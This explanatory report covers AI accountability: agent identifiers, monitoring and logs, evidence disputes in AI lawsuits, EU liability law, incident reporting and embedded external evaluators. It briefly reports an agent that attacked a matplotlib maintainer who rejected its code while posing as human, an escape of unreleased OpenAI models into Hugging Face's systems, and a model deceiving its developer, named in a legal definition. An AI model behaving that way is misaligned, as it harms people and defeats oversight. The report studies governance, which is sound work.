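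An agent identifier lets others know that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark in an image or a short label on a request to a bank's computers. It could also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the companies behind it. If people reported a scam, a regulator could look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. Cursor's customers would also have learned about Kimi from a card, if Cursor had filled it in honestly.

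With real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks suspicious ones. Because the software has to decide immediately, this works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit. Nobody has to store the data.

Activity logs store this information so that investigators can work out what happened after a harm. But some harms take a long time to appear. For example, if many companies let agents hire their staff, a bias might become visible only after years, and only in the combined records. The logs would then have to be kept for longer than the agents themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to delete logs after 72 hours.

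Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping records of what agents do. If people let agents handle their letters, shopping and finances, those records will also reveal much about their private lives. Chan and colleagues suggest that authorities should see only what their task requires, with totals where possible and names only for a compelling reason. This would work well for counting the pharmacies that rely on a model, but less well for catching someone who spreads questions about lethal doses over five apps, because catching deliberate misuse requires knowing more about individual users.

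The measures could also concentrate power. A few cloud companies rent out much of the world's computing power, so they could spot large deployments of agents and ask for proof that the customer monitors them. But Chan and colleagues warn that watching these companies' customers would amount to watching much of society. Banks and websites could also refuse agents without an approved identifier, which would push users towards the big deployers. Having an independent body issue free identifiers would reduce this danger, as would requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

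Adoption has been uneven. Before the paper appeared, cloud providers already screened requests for abuse, and common software for building agents recorded some of the agents' actions. Anthropic now monitors the agents it uses internally. Monitoring and logging mainly help a company see what its own agents do, and outsiders benefit only if the company shares the results. Identifiers are harder to adopt because deployers, banks and websites would have to recognise the same ones. In January 2025, *Governing AI Agents* still described visibility into agents as limited.

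All three measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent for its users. Chan and colleagues expected this to cover a substantial share of activity, partly because in early 2024 the most capable models were available only through such companies. That reason has weakened. The House committees found that American businesses were adopting open-weight models that perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. A cloud provider may never notice someone who runs such a model on a few machines of their own, and that person's agent can avoid identifiers by using a website the way a person would.

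## How does missing information affect oversight and the attribution of harm?

Suppose a patient asks a medicines app whether two drugs are safe to take together. The app answers that they are, and the patient takes both and ends up in hospital. Four firms contributed to that answer. A data supplier sold a collection of medical texts to a developer, which trained a general-purpose model on them and much other data. A third firm fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of medical questions and answers. The deployer then put the fine-tuned model into the app and wrote the app's standing instructions.

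To win compensation, the patient usually has to prove that a firm was careless or that its product was defective, and that this caused the injury. The proof differs for each firm.

| Firm | What the patient has to prove | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The texts contained an error about these drugs that proper checks would have caught, and the model learned it from them | The supplier has the texts and the results of its checks, but only the developer knows how it used the texts |
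| Developer | The model tended to make this kind of mistake, and reasonable testing would have revealed it | The developer has the training records and test results |
| Fine-tuning firm | The extra training introduced the mistake or removed a warning | The firm has its training examples, but a comparison also requires the developer's original model |
| Deployer | The instructions or filters were inadequate, or the firm ignored earlier complaints | The deployer has the instructions, the complaints and perhaps the logs |

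A patient harmed by an AI system's mistake has hospital records and perhaps a screenshot as evidence, and each firm involved can blame another. If the fine-tuning firm replies that the original model already made the mistake, the patient needs a copy of that model to refute the claim, but the developer may have retired the model. Even a deployer willing to help may not know where the mistake originated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that deployers adapt models for the settings where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

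### A circular demand for evidence

Before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a procedure called discovery. A judge can refuse a demand if the evidence would not help enough to justify the cost of producing it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how disputes over these demands unfold when the evidence concerns AI or older automated systems.

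Companies resist disclosure by arguing that the claimant has not shown a need for the evidence, and that even if the need is shown, trade secrecy, users' privacy or the cost of producing the evidence should protect it. The patient therefore has to explain why the developer's test results matter, which is hard without having seen them. Cen and colleagues call this "privatization of proof". A private party controls the evidence and can demand that the claimant justify access to it, but the claimant can't get the facts needed for that justification.

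They trace the companies' advantage to seven sources. Companies control the model, data, internal documentation and logs, and have the expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure needed to make sense of them. Disclosure does little to give others the last three. A patient who received the model's parameters would still have to hire an expert and rent computers to test it.

The team chose the study's cases from its own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches, so the study cannot show how often claims fail for lack of evidence, but it is more useful for understanding how they fail.

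### Twenty-four disputes over DNA software

TrueAllele is a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Defendants in criminal cases have asked for its source code to look for errors, but its maker, Cybergenetics, treats the code as a trade secret. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to the code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

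In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the source code of a DNA-analysis program. The court reasoned that the defence's expert already understood the method from patents and published articles, which weakened the defence's claim to need the code. But a description of a method does not show whether the programmers implemented it correctly.

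A New Jersey appeals court made that point in *State v. Pickett* (2021) and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material. Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than all the studies the state relied on. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence inspect the code in the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic liability of $1 million. The court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible.

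Unlike most claimants, Pickett's lawyers had evidence from a similar program, FST. A federal court had ordered the disclosure of FST's code in an earlier case, and an audit found that the program left out some of the DNA data, a choice not described in its documentation. All three successful requests for TrueAllele's code relied on errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. Disclosure in one case can therefore help claimants in later cases, who lose that help if a settlement keeps the code secret.

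TrueAllele is not general-purpose AI, so it offers only an analogy for language models. A language model's source code would also reveal much less, because most of the model's behaviour depends on parameters learned in training. The 24 disputes do not amount to 24 independent judgments, because they concern one product and the *Pickett* court criticised earlier courts for relying uncritically on the same evidence from the developer.

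### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

In *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, newspapers allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces them. OpenAI let the newspapers search its training data only on machines it controlled. After more than 150 hours of searching, the newspapers lost their programs and search results from one machine. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the lost data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to trace where their articles appeared in the training data.

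They also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles for real users. In November 2024, nearly a year after suing, they learned that OpenAI had not been preserving these logs. OpenAI objected that a broad order to keep them would violate users' privacy. In May 2025, a judge ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations users had deleted.

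That duty ended in September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, but it had to preserve new logs only if they were linked to web domains that the newspapers identified. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs.

OpenAI's privacy objection was reasonable, since most of the people in those logs had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The final arrangement addressed much of it by removing names and limiting the number of logs. But the newspapers needed two years and expensive lawyers to reach that arrangement. A sample of conversations can show a pattern of copying, but the patient needs one particular conversation, which a sample would probably not contain.

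### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose that judges decide such disputes in three steps:

1. The judge compares what each side already has. The request fails if the claimant could prove the case without more access, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. The judge compares the requested access with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the problem behind the claim. The request passes if its benefit to the claimant, divided by its risk to the company, is at least as high as the same ratio for the baseline.
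3. The company may offer a substitute, such as a search tool instead of a full dataset. The substitute has to serve the same purpose without lowering the ratio of benefit to risk.

For the patient, the baseline might be permission to query the version of the app that gave the bad answer. If this access is worth $200,000 to the patient and poses a $50,000 risk to the firms, the ratio of value to risk is 4. Access to all the training data might be worth $5 million but pose a $10 million risk, a ratio of 0.5, so the judge would refuse it.

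The advantage of the test is that a company could no longer end the argument by calling something confidential. Confidentiality would count as a risk, weighted by how likely a leak is. Both benefit and risk would be hard to measure, though. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way, but a dataset can be very expensive to recreate and still prove little. The company knows most about its own risk and has a reason to exaggerate it. The test is also still partly circular, because in the first step the judge has to predict what the evidence could prove before the claimant has seen it.

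### When more records would help

In 2026 an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for building agents, published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected its code. The agent had accounts that made it look human, and *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the person running it could not be identified for more than a week. A record linking the agent to its operator would have shown who was running it, but not why it wrote the attack, which the operator could not determine either.

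Matplotlib's maintainer needed the name of a human being and did not have it, which is a much more ordinary problem than the one Nguyen and colleagues describe. They argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries, and they are right that nobody can usefully sue or punish an AI agent.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff cannot get existing records that he needs to test his claim. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening software, and alleges that it rejected him because of his race, age and disabilities. Testing the claim requires data on who applied, how the software scored them and who advanced. The data are on Workday's servers, but Workday says they belong to the employers, and the employers refer Mobley's lawyers back to Workday.

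CoreLogic, which screens prospective tenants, tracked race only for applicants whom its software matched with a criminal record. Nobody could compare outcomes across all applicants, and a court order could not have produced the records claimants needed because CoreLogic never collected them.

When a system is simple, full access can be enough to reveal its flaws. Idaho used a statistical formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and in *K.W. v. Armstrong* the claimants obtained its data, its weights and each person's results. They also asked for the state's accuracy tests and learned there were none. The court found the tool unconstitutional and ordered the state to redesign it and test it regularly.

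For a more complicated system, even extensive access may not be enough. Teachers in Houston challenged scores that the school district used to decide whom to dismiss. Their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still failed to reproduce the scores, because each score depended on everyone else's. Data on all the students and teachers might have allowed the expert to reproduce them.

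### When causation stays unclear

Suppose that all four firms give the patient everything they have. An expert asks the original model the patient's question 1,000 times and gets the dangerous answer 20 times. (Language models' answers vary because their wording is usually partly random.) The fine-tuned model, also asked 1,000 times, gives the dangerous answer 60 times. Fine-tuning has tripled the risk, and about 40 of every 60 dangerous answers would not have occurred without it.

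A civil court that requires only that a claim be more likely true than not might accept this as proof against the fine-tuning firm. But no record can show whether the patient's answer was one of the 40, or whether the patient would have taken the pills anyway. The experiment could not have been run with information missing, and even with full information it gives only a probability that the fine-tuning caused the harm.

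Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that courts can assign responsibility without understanding how a model works internally. People chose the model's goal, training data, setting and safeguards. A court can trace those decisions and hold each firm responsible according to how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. A patient harmed by a fine-tuned model, for example, could focus on whether the firm that fine-tuned it skipped an obvious safety test.

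This is a sensible way to judge carelessness, and it makes the firms' internal records more important because they document the decisions. It is less useful for showing that a careless decision caused a particular injury. Hilbert accepts that the problems of proving fault inside an opaque model and dividing responsibility among many firms remain unresolved.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harms from AI, because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks and because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. More disclosure would address the first problem but only part of the second.

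### Shifting the burden of proof in Europe

Another response is to require less proof from the claimant, as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and claimants do not have to prove that the maker was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove.

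If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

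A further presumption applies when a claimant has received the evidence but still faces excessive difficulty, for technical or scientific reasons, in proving the defect or the causal link. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. This presumption would help the patient with the 40 answers in 60.

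Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. Courts must also limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. The circular demand is weaker but remains, because the patient still needs some evidence to make the claim plausible.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the deployer deleted its logs long before the lawsuit, the patient probably could not treat the missing logs as a refusal to disclose, and might then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

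The directive also leaves out many kinds of harm. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves, so Mobley's complaint would fall outside it. Free open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a product can be liable for that product.

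A separate AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims over discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and planned to withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

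### Reporting to authorities

Lawsuits deal with harms one at a time, but an authority can compare many cases. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, with no human taking part in the decisions. Each person could see only their own accusation. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings and determined that 93% involved no fraud. Cen and colleagues point out that no individual claimant could have carried out that review.

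An authority can do this only if it has the records. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, one of the papers the 2024 report cites for its claim about tracking, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts. Each group would receive the information it needs, and the most sensitive details would go to fewer people. Confidential reporting avoids many of the objections to publication, but the public has to trust that the regulator understands the reports and acts on them.

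California's SB 53 requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

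These duties would do little for the patient. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm to one patient from a wrong answer about two drugs falls far below that threshold, and the deployer of a medicines app does not develop such models. The state also exempts incident reports from its public records law, which encourages candour but means that an injured person cannot simply request a report and use it in court.

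### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies write their own incident reports, and only after something has gone wrong. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators examine their work from the inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outsiders previously tested mainly the finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the escape of OpenAI's unreleased models into Hugging Face's systems. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

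Evaluators had previously worked under tighter restrictions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators moved into Anthropic and that the company gave up its veto over their conclusions. Anthropic kept a right to redact. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact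 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to reach that judgment without the private version of the risk report and the many other unpublished data that METR had seen.

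The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

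This is much better than an undisclosed redaction, because readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but the redactions prevent them from examining it.
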